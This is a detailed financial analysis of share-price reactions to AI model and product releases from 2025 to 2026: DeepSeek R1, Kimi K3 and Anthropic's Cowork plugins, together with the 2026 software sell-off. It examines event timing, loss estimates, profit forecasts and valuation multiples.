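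Investors may have waited until outsiders had checked DeepSeek's claims, which would have been sensible. Or they may not have paid attention until the app became popular. The number of downloads is weak evidence of how many chips a model needs, so in that case the timing of the crash depended on attention rather than on new information about Nvidia's cash flows.

The delay also makes the reaction harder to measure. A three-day event window centred on the release date would have missed the crash. Taboga instead follows market commentary on when prices moved, and measures from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. But a researcher who picks the window because prices fell in it is bound to find a fall. Dating the event by the app's ranking would depend less on the price moves. Measuring the whole week from the release would also avoid the problem, but it would include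 more unrelated news.

Taboga measures from one closing price to another, so the January window covers one trading day and the July window covers two. A 1.5% fall is more unusual in one day than over two, so the two market-wide declines were less similar than they look. The January trading day was also the worst for Nvidia and the main American chip index since March 2020, according to iTiger's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Has Wall Street Bullish on Software Stocks*.

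### How much of the July fall was due to K3?

Taboga describes the reaction to K3 as immediate, but much of the fall in chip shares may have come before American investors had heard of it. Taboga and Gordon date the launch to Thursday 16 July, while Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) dates it to Friday. Both dates can be right, because Friday morning in China is Thursday evening in New York. The Reuters report on Thursday's trading, published in The Straits Times as *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), discusses the fall in chip shares at length without mentioning K3.

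The S&P 500 lost 0.5% on Thursday and 1.0% on Friday, when K3 was in the news. But the chip index fell 4.3% on Thursday and only 1.6% on Friday. About half of Nvidia's loss and two thirds of Alphabet's also came on Thursday. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) linked Alphabet's fall to reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. On the same day, a Federal Reserve official called for modestly higher interest rates, which would tend to raise discount rates.

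Chip shares were already very volatile. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that the chip index had lost 12% in two sessions at the start of the month. By the close on 16 July, it was more than 22% below its June high, according to 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026). A two-day fall of 5.8% was therefore not exceptional that month, and it would be hard to attribute to K3 even if the timing were clear.

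Taboga lists three confounders for July 2026: company earnings reports, the wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The January window also overlapped with an earnings season. The paper does not separate the effect of either release from other news or claim that the releases caused the price moves. It also does not treat the observed falls as an upper limit on the releases' effect, since good news on the same days may have hidden part of it.

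The losses of rival Chinese developers are easier to link to K3. Zhipu fell by 28.5% and MiniMax by 15.6% on Friday alone, and TechWeb that day linked the falls to K3's launch. The Standard reported that Goldman Sachs attributed them to concern about unstable prices and how long any Chinese developer could keep its lead. Zhipu's shares had risen by as much as 40% on 22 June, so investors may also have had other reasons to sell quickly.

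Some investors did interpret K3 as they had interpreted R1. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says they feared that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing power. Events over the following days gave that fear little support. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Chinese chipmakers' shares rose on the Monday after the launch because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on infrastructure, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

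### Was the January 2025 fall a mistake?

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, although investors who sold its shares in January 2025 apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips. Cloud companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and their purchases from it are part of their capital spending, so the increase makes a general cutback unlikely. Other companies in the supply chain were expanding too. In July 2026, TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, raised its planned capital spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, 金融界 reported.

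Nvidia's sales alone do not show whether the cloud companies earned enough from this spending, because a cloud company can buy chips and still fail to rent them out profitably. Some evidence on this came on 30 July 2026, when Microsoft's shares jumped after signs that its AI spending was turning into profits, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 7/30/2026* (2026).

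People also used much more AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to many models, weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share handled by the closed models of four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but usage of those models still grew almost fortyfold. Part of this growth may reflect OpenRouter's own popularity. The falling share suggests that the advantages Taboga credits to established developers do not stop customers from switching when the savings are large enough.

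The argument that the fall was an error relies on the Jevons paradox, which holds that when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people can use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If a task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, demand for chips falls only if the number of tasks grows less than tenfold. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already making this argument publicly on the day of the crash, and Bank of America's analysts made it the day after.

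But nobody could know in January 2025 how fast usage would grow. Suppose investors decided there was a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change. The shares should then have fallen by about 17%, as they did. Strong sales afterwards do not show that this risk was imaginary.

A quick recovery would not show whether the fall was justified either. After a 17% fall, a share must rise by about 20% to regain its earlier price. According to InternetUA's summary, American technology shares soon started rising again after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. Those announcements were new information about demand for chips, so investors could reasonably have sold before them and bought afterwards. By July 2026 Nvidia was the world's most valuable company, though it briefly lost that position to Apple on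 17 July.

The direction of the January move is easier to justify than its size. The probability argument requires investors to have gone from ignoring the risk to giving it a one-in-three chance in a single trading day, even though the model had been available for a week and its reported training cost had been public for a month. Investors seem more likely to have suddenly noticed the risk than to have carefully revised their forecasts. Still, if the risk was real and they had overlooked it, the shares were priced too high before the crash.

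### Companies that buy AI

Software companies pay AI developers and cloud providers for the models inside their products, so cheaper AI should lower their costs. Investors seem to have reasoned this way in January 2025. Shares in Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, rose 8% in the first two days of the week Nvidia crashed, according to iTiger. McKenna reported that two other software companies, ServiceNow and HubSpot, also rose sharply that week. Bank of America's analysts expected cheaper models to speed up businesses' adoption of AI, but did not expect meaningful revenue from it until 2026 or 2027.

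The evidence for July 2026 is more mixed. Salesforce and Adobe were up more than 4% during trading on 16 July after a weak start, according to 东方财富网's *AI应用软件股低开高走 赛富时、Adobe涨超4%* (2026). If American investors learned of K3 only that evening, its release cannot explain the gain. Constantin had already described investors moving money from chip shares into software at the beginning of the month, which would explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

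On 17 July shares in Cadence, which sells chip design software, fell 9.5%, and those of its competitor Synopsys fell about 8%. *Stock Market Update*, from the market news service Briefing.com, linked Cadence's fall to a Bloomberg story that K3 had designed a working chip in 48 hours using free, open-source tools instead of commercial software. Cheaper AI might lower these companies' costs, but investors now had a reason to fear that customers would need less of their software. Salesforce and its peers had gained from cheaper AI in January 2025, but within about a year the same fear was leading investors to sell software shares.

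## The software sell-off of early 2026

On 3 February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by almost 16%. Many investors blamed a free tool for company lawyers that Anthropic had released four days earlier. The tool consisted largely of written instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Software shares had already been through their worst month since 2008, and they did not reach their low until April.

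### What Anthropic released

On 12 January, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent, meaning an AI program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A user gives it a goal and access to a folder, and it reads, edits and creates files there, for example turning screenshots into a list of expenses. At first it was available only to subscribers to one of the paid plans using Apple computers, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Team and business plans got access on 23 January, and a Windows version followed on 10 February, a week after the crash.

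On 30 January Anthropic added eleven plugins to Cowork, each adapting it to a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists plugins for sales, finance, marketing, customer support and legal work. They were open-source, so anyone could copy and change them. Shared Context's *Knowledge Work Plugins*, which reproduces Anthropic's documentation, describes them as text files with "no code, no infrastructure, no build steps". In Reed Smith's *Claude Cowork legal plugin*, a lawyer at the firm called the legal plugin "a set of high-quality system prompts and workflow maps".

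A company using the legal plugin first writes its negotiating positions into a file. The example in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin* sets a standard liability cap of 12 months of fees, allows caps of six to 24 months, and refers unlimited liability to someone more senior. When a user uploads a contract, Claude compares each clause with these positions, marks it green, yellow or red, and suggests new wording for the yellow and red clauses. Other commands sort incoming confidentiality agreements, look up existing contracts with a supplier and draft standard replies.

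The plugin could not replace a lawyer, and Anthropic told users to have a lawyer check its output. Its default positions reflected American law. The documentation lists connections to chat, file storage, office and contract-management software, but not to a database of court decisions, so it was no substitute for Westlaw. Sheena Ferrari, who has run legal operations at several technology companies, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that she would have to hire someone to set it up. Jenn McCarron, who used to run legal operations at Netflix, thought some of its features were ahead of what large legal departments had, but said it was "not a platform".

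Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling AI tools to lawyers well before the plugin, and Legora's ran on models from developers like Anthropic. LawNext's *Anthropic's legal plugin for Claude Cowork may be the opening salvo* (2026) pointed out that the plugin differed because a model developer was now offering the finished workflow directly to the customer. Investors therefore learned more about Anthropic's plans than about Claude's abilities.

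### The date of the legal plugin

Anthropic released its Cowork plugins on Friday, 30 January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) described them that day, and Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gives the same date. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, wrongly dates the release to 2 February, and *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* (2026) wrongly dates it to 3 February.

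Investors had all of Monday to sell, but the steep falls in legal and data companies came on Tuesday. The later dates therefore make the market's reaction look immediate. An event study with a three-day window centred on the true date would cover Thursday 29 January to Monday 2 February, so it would miss the crash and include a 10% fall in Microsoft's shares after its quarterly results. DeepSeek R1 had caused the same difficulty a year earlier.

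### The falls of 3 and 5 February

The selling on 3 February began in London before American markets opened. It started with legal and data companies, then spread to most of the software sector. The table shows how some of these shares moved that day and on 24 February, when Anthropic announced partnerships with several software companies. The February and year-to-date figures come mainly from Reuters and from Fintool's *Software Stocks Stage Relief Rally as Anthropic Pivots from Disruption to Partnership* (2026).

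| Company | Main business | 3 February | 24 February | 2026 up to 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | −19.7% | +2.6% | over −30% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database and software | −16% | +11.8% | −28% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific data | −14% | | |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax data | −13% | | |
| FactSet | Financial data | −10.5% | +6.3% | −29% |
| Salesforce | Customer management | | +4.2% | −27% |
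| ServiceNow | Workflow software | | +2.1% | −30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | | +0.3% | −43% |
| Asana | Project management | | +7.8% | −45% |

Some reports give Thomson Reuters' loss during trading, which was nearly 18%. The S&P 500's software and services index fell nearly 4%, Microsoft 2.9% and the S&P 500 0.8%. Investors were thus distinguishing at least roughly between companies by their exposure, which supports the view that the plugin caused the legal companies' additional losses.

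But the distinction was rough. Richard Tromans, a legal strategist quoted by Bloomberg Law, thought the plugin mainly threatened companies that do basic contract review, and most of those have no listed shares. Investors who wanted to sell them had to sell larger listed companies in the same field instead. The French advertising group Publicis fell over 9%, but it had just reported its results. Apollo, KKR and other investment firms fell between 3% and 11% because investors feared that weak software companies would fail to repay their loans.

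Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the trading desk of the investment bank Jefferies, nicknamed the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse". In Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’*, he described clients as "just selling everything" and said they "don't care about the price". Such selling can push a share price below any reasonable estimate of the value of its cash flows, though a trader sees only one bank's clients.

On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it presented as especially good at financial research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that FactSet fell another 10% and that the credit-rating companies S&P Global and Moody's also dropped sharply. OpenAI released a new coding model and a platform for managing agents at about the same time, so the losses cannot all be attributed to one product.

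### From $285 billion to $2 trillion

Published estimates of the damage differ by a factor of seven, mostly because they cover different periods and groups of shares.

| Loss | Period | Shares covered |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February, or the two days to 3 February | Software, financial services and asset managers |
| $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index |
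| About $1 trillion | 28 January to about 6 February | The same index |
| About $2 trillion | September 2025 to early February 2026 | Software shares in the IGV fund |

The smallest figure is the least certain because sources disagree about what it covers. Kahn applies it to technology shares in the 24 hours after the plugin's release, while *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* applies it to the S&P software index on 3 February. TechnTrek (2026) applies it to the wider group in the table over two days. The wider group is more plausible. In Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026), a loss of $830 billion corresponds to a fall of nearly 13% in the index, so the index's fall of nearly 4% on 3 February was worth only about $230 billion.

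The trillion-dollar figure comes from Information Age. The two-trillion-dollar figure comes from Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, which measures from the September peak of IGV, an exchange-traded fund of North American software shares that had since fallen 32%. Fintool counts the $830 billion from the plugins' release, but Reuters counted it from two days earlier. Only the $285 billion can be read as a response to the plugins, and only if nothing else moved share prices at the time.

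### Software had already fallen

The S&P North American software index lost 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008. By 6 February it was down more than 20% for the year, according to Struta (2026), while the S&P 500 was flat. Roughly three quarters of the software loss had come by the end of January, and Anthropic released the plugins on the last trading day of that month.

The shorter window gives a similar result. The S&P 500's software and services index lost nearly 13% between 28 January and 4 February, and about 9 points of that came before trading began on 3 February. Microsoft's results account for much of that early loss. They showed slowing growth in cloud sales, which made investors question its spending on AI. Since Microsoft makes up more than half of the S&P 500's software group, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the group by over 5% even if no other share moves. Bloomberg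 also mentions disappointing reports from ServiceNow and the German company SAP, and Google's Project Genie, which hurt video-game shares.

The plugins cannot have caused losses that came before them. Anthropic may still have contributed to the January fall, because it released Cowork on 12 January and Bloomberg credits Cowork with "supercharging disruption fears". Investors may have been revising their view of software all winter, and the plugins gave them one more piece of evidence. The decline had begun in the autumn. Between 29 October and 5 February, Oracle lost nearly half its value and ServiceNow more than 40%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026).

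So the plugin was probably the main cause of the fall in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom shares on 3 February, and a minor cause of the fall in software shares as a whole. A 4% fall in a day is also less unusual after a month like January, which makes it harder to tell the effect of one announcement from continued selling.

### Three ways to lose revenue

Investors who sold because they expected lower cash flows saw three main threats. One was to seat-based pricing, in which a customer pays for each employee who uses the software. Suppose a customer has 1,000 users and pays $50 a month for each, or $600,000 a year. If AI lets 800 people do the same work, the bill drops to $480,000, even though the customer depends on the software as much as before. Savings on staff made companies more valuable after ChatGPT's release, but they reduce the revenue of suppliers that charge by headcount. Jonathan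 McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that this threat made long-term valuations harder to defend.

Customers may also use AI to write their own software instead of renting it. In late 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing web pages, with a system it wrote using AI, and saved tens of thousands of dollars in fees. That company is not a typical customer, because its business is AI coding. A spokesman for Sanity said that the product also helped people work together, which Cursor's version could not easily reproduce.

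The economists and historians whom Kahn interviewed doubted that many others would follow. James Cortada, a historian of information technology, said that rewriting a payroll system with AI was like changing the tyres on a moving car. But Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, noted that a customer might experiment with its own software just to get better terms from a supplier, so a software company could lose revenue even if it kept all its customers. Hart also said that AI makes it cheaper for suppliers to tailor a product to each customer, which gives customers less reason to build their own.

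The third threat, which the plugins made concrete, is that AI developers may sell agents that do the work themselves. The developers need the revenue to pay for their huge investments. Agents can also make it easier for users to leave established software. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* observes that people often stay with a product to avoid learning another, and an agent can operate the unfamiliar one for them. Analysts at the research company Gartner thought Cowork could disrupt individual tasks but not replace the applications that run critical business operations.

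Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the fear illogical, arguing that agents will use existing software rather than reinvent it. That is a better answer to the second and third threats than to the first. If ten agents do the work of a hundred employees, the software is still in use, but the vendor has to find a new way to charge for it.

Thomson Reuters, RELX and FactSet were among the hardest hit, even though they own a great deal of data that nobody else has, which is supposed to be established companies' best protection against competition from AI. The plugin may have threatened a different part of their business. Software that automates legal work was a major focus for growth at Thomson Reuters, and Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* identified it, more than the database, as the part at risk. Another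 possibility is that investors did not look closely at what the plugin did.

### The partnerships of 24 February

Software shares fell to a ten-month low on 23 February. The day before, Citrini Research had published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI pushes unemployment to 10.2%. On the 23rd, IBM's shares also had their worst day in more than 25 years after Anthropic described how Claude could be used with old computer systems.

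A day later Anthropic presented new plugins and connections to other companies' products. The partners included FactSet, DocuSign, LegalZoom, the London Stock Exchange Group and Salesforce's messaging service Slack (Benzinga, 2026). Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, took part in the event, and the company's shares rose 11.8%. The software and services index rose only 1.3% and was still down 23% for the year (Reuters, 2026).

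If investors had sold Thomson Reuters because they thought Anthropic would compete with it, evidence of cooperation was a good reason to buy, so both the fall and the later rise could have reflected news about cash flows. Suppose the company is worth 100 if Anthropic remains a partner and 50 if it becomes a full competitor. A price of 84 after the crash implies a 32% chance of competition. The shares drifted lower over the next three weeks, to about 78 on this scale, which implies a chance of about 44%. To explain the rise, the partnership news would have had to reduce that chance to about 25%.

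That is a big change of mind, given that connecting Claude to FactSet's data does not stop Anthropic from offering its own finance tools. Anthropic had published a finance plugin only weeks before. The other two threats also remained, because a partner's customers can still employ fewer people or write their own software. If news with so little substance can raise a company's value by an eighth, the equally insubstantial news of 30 January was a weak reason to cut it by a sixth. At least one of the two moves was probably too large, though we cannot tell which from the prices alone.

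Thomson Reuters also announced that day that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, had passed one million users, according to GMT8 Press, so the partnership may explain only part of its gain. Asana, which Benzinga did not name as a partner, gained 7.8%, more than FactSet or Salesforce. It had also fallen the furthest of the companies in the table. *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026) quotes the strategist Dennis Dick's opinion that software was "massively oversold", which fits Asana's fall and rebound. After its jump, Thomson Reuters was still more than a tenth below its price before 3 February.

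Anthropic then both competed and cooperated with established legal software companies. On 12 May it released twelve more legal plugins and over 20 connections to legal software. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) reported that legal professionals had become more engaged users of Cowork than people in any other kind of office work. By then, according to LawNext's *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026), CoCounsel ran on Claude, and Claude could also use CoCounsel. Investors who sold in early February were right that Anthropic would push further into legal work, but it also needed the established companies' products, as those who bought on 24 February had expected.

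### The low in April

The recovery continued beyond the first day, and by 11 March the IGV fund was 14% above its 23 February level (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). It then lost those gains. Kumaresan (2026) reported in *IGV ETF Logs Worst Quarter Since 2008 Crisis* that the first quarter was the fund's worst since 2008, and that Salesforce, ServiceNow and the personnel-software company Workday each lost more than 30%.

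In the second week of April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave only about 40 organisations access. The software and services index fell 2.6% on 9 April, leaving it down 25.5% for the year. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) linked the fall to Mythos, but also to worries about loans to software companies and a shaky truce between the United States and Iran. Investors already knew about Mythos the day before, when relief over the truce lifted the market. Bloomberg Law's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) reported that an index of SaaS companies was by then down almost 40% for the year.

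The IGV fund hit its low on Friday 10 April, its lowest close since November 2023. Over the next three sessions it gained more than 11%, and Oracle gained 24%. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2026), in *Wall Street goes bottom fishing in beaten-down software stocks*, put the fund's remaining loss for the year at 22%, which implies a loss of about 30% at the low. They also noted that the threat from AI was much easier to see in investors' mood than in the companies' accounts, and that analysts were still raising their profit forecasts.

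## Did profit forecasts fall with software prices?

Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for the software industry while its shares fell between January and April 2026, and if anything they raised them. Measured against those forecasts, the entire fall came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Some observers thought investors had seen a threat too distant for the forecasts to show, while others thought investors had panicked. A few attributed much of the fall to interest rates, short sellers and funds that had to sell.

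### What analysts expected

In early February, *Tech Wreck* (Anderson, 2026) reported that forecasts of the next twelve months' profits at Microsoft, ServiceNow, Salesforce and Oracle had all risen over the previous six months, some by more than 10%. The forecasts had risen again as the companies published their results, while the shares kept falling.

The table gives industry-wide forecasts. The LSEG figures come from Dhillon and from Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. The Bloomberg figures come from the broker Saxo (2026). The 20 February figures come from Fynsa's *International Equity Investment Opportunities* (2026), and the 18 March figure comes from Invezz's *Has the software selloff bottomed out?* (2026).

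| Date in 2026 | Group | Profit growth | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | S&P 500 software and services (LSEG) | 13.4% in 2026 | 12.9% in 2026 |
| 20 February | S&P 500 software | 16.8% in 2026 | 16.5% in 2026 |
| End of February | Software and services (Bloomberg) | 15.7% in 2027 | |
| 18 March | S&P 500 software and services | about 21% in 2026, up from 17% | |
| End of March | S&P 500 software and services (LSEG) | 13.8% in 2026 | |
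| 17 April | Software and services (Bloomberg) | 16.5% in 2027 | |

The forecasts differ in level partly because they cover different groups of companies. The wider groups include IT consultancies such as Accenture, which have been growing more slowly. *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026) reports that software companies' profits rose 28% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while IT services companies' profits rose 10%. Only changes within one series are therefore informative. LSEG's forecast for 2026 rose by 0.4 percentage points in six weeks, and Bloomberg's forecast for 2027 rose by 0.8 points in seven weeks, while share prices were falling towards their April low.

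Analysts did cut some forecasts. Dhillon's note scores the 30 companies in the group by how analysts have been revising their estimates. Seventeen had clearly positive scores, and analysts had raised their 2026 profit forecasts for these by an average of 3.4%. Only three had clearly negative scores, and analysts had cut their forecasts for those by an average of 2.1%. By then the median company's shares had fallen 37.6% from their peak.

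### Splitting the fall into profits and multiples

A share price equals the forecast profit per share times the forward price-earnings ratio, which investors also call the multiple. Dhillon put the group 26.8% below its high, and its forward price-earnings ratio at 22.7, down from 32.6 at the peak in late October. The price was therefore at 73.2% of its peak and the multiple at 22.7/32.6 = 69.6%. The change in forecast profits follows:

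0.732 = 0.696 × 1.051

Forecast profits rose by about 5%, while the ratio of share prices to forecast profits fell by about 30% from 32.6. If the ratio had not changed, the shares would have gained about 5%. Dhillon says the ratio fell by 25%, but that does not match its starting and ending values. A 25% fall would also mean that forecasts had dropped by about 2%, yet Dhillon writes in the same note that they were at a record high.

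The record high overstates how much analysts raised their forecasts. A forecast for "the next twelve months" covers a later period each month, so in a growing industry it rises even if analysts change nothing. At a growth rate of 13.4% a year, this adds about 4% between late October and mid-February, so only about one point of the 5% increase came from upward revisions.

By 9 April the index was down 25.5% for the year, compared with 19.0% in Dhillon's note, a further fall of 8%. If forward profits rose another 2% in those seven weeks, mostly through the same rolling effect, the multiple had dropped to about 20, or 37% below its October level. The S&P 500 traded at 19.8 times forward profits on 2 April, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). By then, investors were paying hardly more for a dollar of software profit than for one at the average large company.

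Other measures show even larger falls. Goldman Sachs strategists put the industry's multiple at about 20, down from 35 in late 2025, in a note that Webull summarised. Longport's *Software Stocks Plunge, Yet Wall Street Dismisses Fears* reports that a broader index of North American software shares traded at about 21 times forward profits in April, down from nearly 40 the previous July.

Past profits held up too. Carson Group's *Software's Selloff (Revisited)* (2026) found that the IGV fund's 36% fall over 30 weeks was almost exactly as deep and as long as the average bear market in which earnings decline. But the industry's profits over the previous twelve months had just reached a high.

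### Why the reported success rates differ

Fourth-quarter 2025 results offer another check on the forecasts, but published figures for the share of software companies that beat expectations range from 67% to 100%. Neuberger Berman's *Software Leads AI-Driven Tech Rout* gives 67% for software companies in the S&P 500 that had reported by early February. Fynsa gave 100% on 20 February, when 36% of software companies had reported.

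The two figures cannot both describe the same companies' profits. If every company that had reported by 20 February beat its profit forecast, so did those that had reported two weeks earlier. Neuberger Berman refers to earnings, but 67% is probably the share that beat sales forecasts. The article compares it with 83% "overall", which is also too high to be the share of S&P 500 companies that beat profit forecasts. Butters put that share at 74% in mid-February. The 83% is closer to the share of technology companies that beat sales forecasts, which Butters put at 90% and ActivTrades' *Software Stocks Slide Despite Rising Earnings Forecasts* (2026) at 88%.

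Few companies had reported by early February, so a single result could shift the percentages. If four out of six had beaten a forecast, for example, a seventh company beating it would raise the rate from 67% to 71%. By mid-March nearly all had reported, and Invezz put the share of S&P 500 software companies that beat profit forecasts at 93%.

That is a good result but not a surprising one, because over the past five years 78% of S&P 500 companies have beaten profit forecasts in a typical quarter. Investors expect companies to beat forecasts, and according to Butters the shares of those that did so this time rose by an average of only 0.9% around the announcement.

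### A loss too distant for the forecasts

The fall in software prices may reflect lower expected cash flows beyond the next two years, which account for most of a software company's value. AllMind's *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets* reports Goldman Sachs estimates that terminal value makes up about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value, and that lowering expected long-term growth by one percentage point would cut the value of the index's companies by about 15%. By that rule of thumb, investors needed to lower their long-term growth expectations for software by only about two percentage points to justify a 30% fall.

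The change must be bigger for the hypothetical company from the beginning of the report, because its growth differs only after year ten. Each row below shows a change to one assumption that alone would lower the company's value by 30%.

| Assumption | Original | Needed for a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after year ten | 3% | −1.9% |
| Growth in years four to ten | 10% | 2.7% |
| Chance of earning nothing after year ten | 0% | 47% |
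| Required return | 9% | 11.3% |

At the April multiple of about 20, growth after year ten would have to be about −4.4%. Investors were even more pessimistic about some companies. Adobe's multiple was below 10 in April, according to Longport, compared with an average of 30 over the previous decade. If Adobe paid out all its profits and investors required a return of 9% a year, a multiple of 10 would imply that profits shrink by 1% a year from next year onwards.

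This is plausible if AI agents reduce the number of people who use a program. An early sign came in March, when Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026) reported that seat growth had begun to slow along with hiring, although analysts were still raising their profit forecasts for many software companies. A customer with a three-year contract cannot cut its seats until renewal, so a slowdown may take time to reach revenue.

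Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026) estimates that software prices implied medium-term sales growth of 15–20% a year at their recent peak, but only 5–10% by mid-February. Analysts were still forecasting about 15%. Goldman's strategists derived the implied growth from valuation multiples, so the drop in their estimate restates the fall in prices. It doesn't show that investors actually expected slower growth or had good grounds to expect it.

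Goldman's medium term runs to 2028. If investors expected growth to drop that much by then, either analysts will have to cut their forecasts fairly soon or investors will be proved wrong. A threat that begins after year ten would take much longer to test. The longest industry forecasts in the table run only to 2027, and analysts raised those.

### The case for an overreaction

Many people in finance and technology thought investors had overreacted. Jensen Huang had called the fear illogical because AI agents would use existing software. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Goldman Sachs' chief executive, David Solomon, called the sell-off "too broad". It also reported the technology analyst Dan Ives's argument that new competitors would struggle against companies like Salesforce, which have decades of data and their customers' trust. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO, in *Software stocks tumble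 as investors hit AI panic button*, attributed the fall mainly to sentiment, though it agreed that AI would put pressure on companies that charge per user.

JPMorgan strategists led by Dubravko Lakos-Bujas wrote that prices reflected worst-case scenarios that were unlikely to come true "over the next three to six months", according to Reuters' *AI disruption fears create buying chance in US software stocks, strategists say* (2026). That may be a good reason to expect a rebound, but it does not show that the shares were underpriced, because few sellers expected the industry to collapse that soon. Deutsche Bank's strategists similarly said they had found no software company that expected AI to reduce its revenue in 2026, but their evidence covers one year and comes from companies with an interest in reassuring investors.

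A better argument is that investors sold good and bad companies alike. Goldman analyst Matthew Martino accepted that AI made software's future more uncertain, but thought investors had marked shares down "broadly rather than selectively". Agents should do the most harm to products that are little more than a convenient interface for human users, and they may increase demand for data management and security. Yet in Dhillon's note, application software was 28.1% below its peak, and systems software, which includes operating systems and other basic infrastructure, was down by a similar 25.6%.

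That comparison is imperfect because Microsoft dominates systems software and had problems of its own. Anderson noted that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had 15 million subscribers out of a potential 450 million. Investors who sold Microsoft may have worried about its spending on AI rather than about customers replacing its software.

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought investors were contradicting themselves by selling shares in cloud companies because AI might not earn enough to justify the spending on it, and shares in software companies because AI might be good enough to replace their products. Dubach agreed that these could not both be true. If businesses replaced software with AI on a large scale, the owners of the data centres should earn a great deal from it. AI services were bringing in only about $25 billion a year in direct revenue, while the companies building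 the infrastructure were spending over $400 billion.

But two groups of investors may disagree, with one selling cloud shares and the other selling software. A single investor can also consistently sell both. Suppose software and cloud shares each start at 100, and investors then see two possible futures:

| | Chance | Software shares | Cloud shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replace much existing software | 40% | 30 | 120 |
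| AI disappoints | 60% | 100 | 70 |
| Average, which sets the price | | 72 | 90 |

Each future is bad for only one of the two groups, but both groups' share prices fall. Another plausible future is bad for both. If competition among developers makes capable AI cheap, customers may replace their software while the cloud companies struggle to recover their investment. Investors had already been prompted to consider cheap AI a year earlier, when DeepSeek R1 was released. So Arya's argument does not show that the prices were inconsistent.

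### Interest rates

Joseph Sweeney, an adviser at the research company IBRS, thought AI was getting too much of the blame for the fall in software share prices. In *SaaSpocalypse?* (2026), he argues that shares in technology companies, whose profits lie mostly far in the future, lose value when government bond yields rise. Saxo also thought that worries about inflation and interest rates had helped push down software shares, and that they recovered in April partly because those worries eased.

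Higher interest rates could explain the direction of the move in software prices, but not its size. In the worked example, the required return has to rise by 2.3 percentage points to lower the company's value by 30%. A rise that large in bond yields would have hurt nearly all shares. Goldman estimates that terminal value makes up 75% of the S&P 500's value, compared with 64% for the hypothetical company. If so, the index is at least as sensitive to interest rates as that company. But the S&P 500's multiple fell only from 22.0 at the end of December to 21.5 in mid-February.

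Interest rates may have mattered more by April, when the index's multiple had dropped to 19.8, about 10% lower than in December. If the index's multiple was about the same in October as in December, the market-wide decline accounts for a little under a quarter of the fall in software's multiple. Rates were not the only reason for the market-wide decline, since the conflict between the United States and Iran was also unsettling investors.

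Investors may instead have required a higher return from software shares alone. Martino thought that the uncertainty about AI "warrants a higher risk premium", the extra return investors want for bearing risk. This is consistent with software falling much further than the market, but so are lower expected cash flows, and share prices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

### Short sellers and forced selling

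A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, measured short selling by the share of the software industry's market value that was on loan. That share was a little over 0.6% in the summer of 2025, 0.845% at the end of December and 1.2% by 20 January, so most of the increase came before Anthropic released its plugins.

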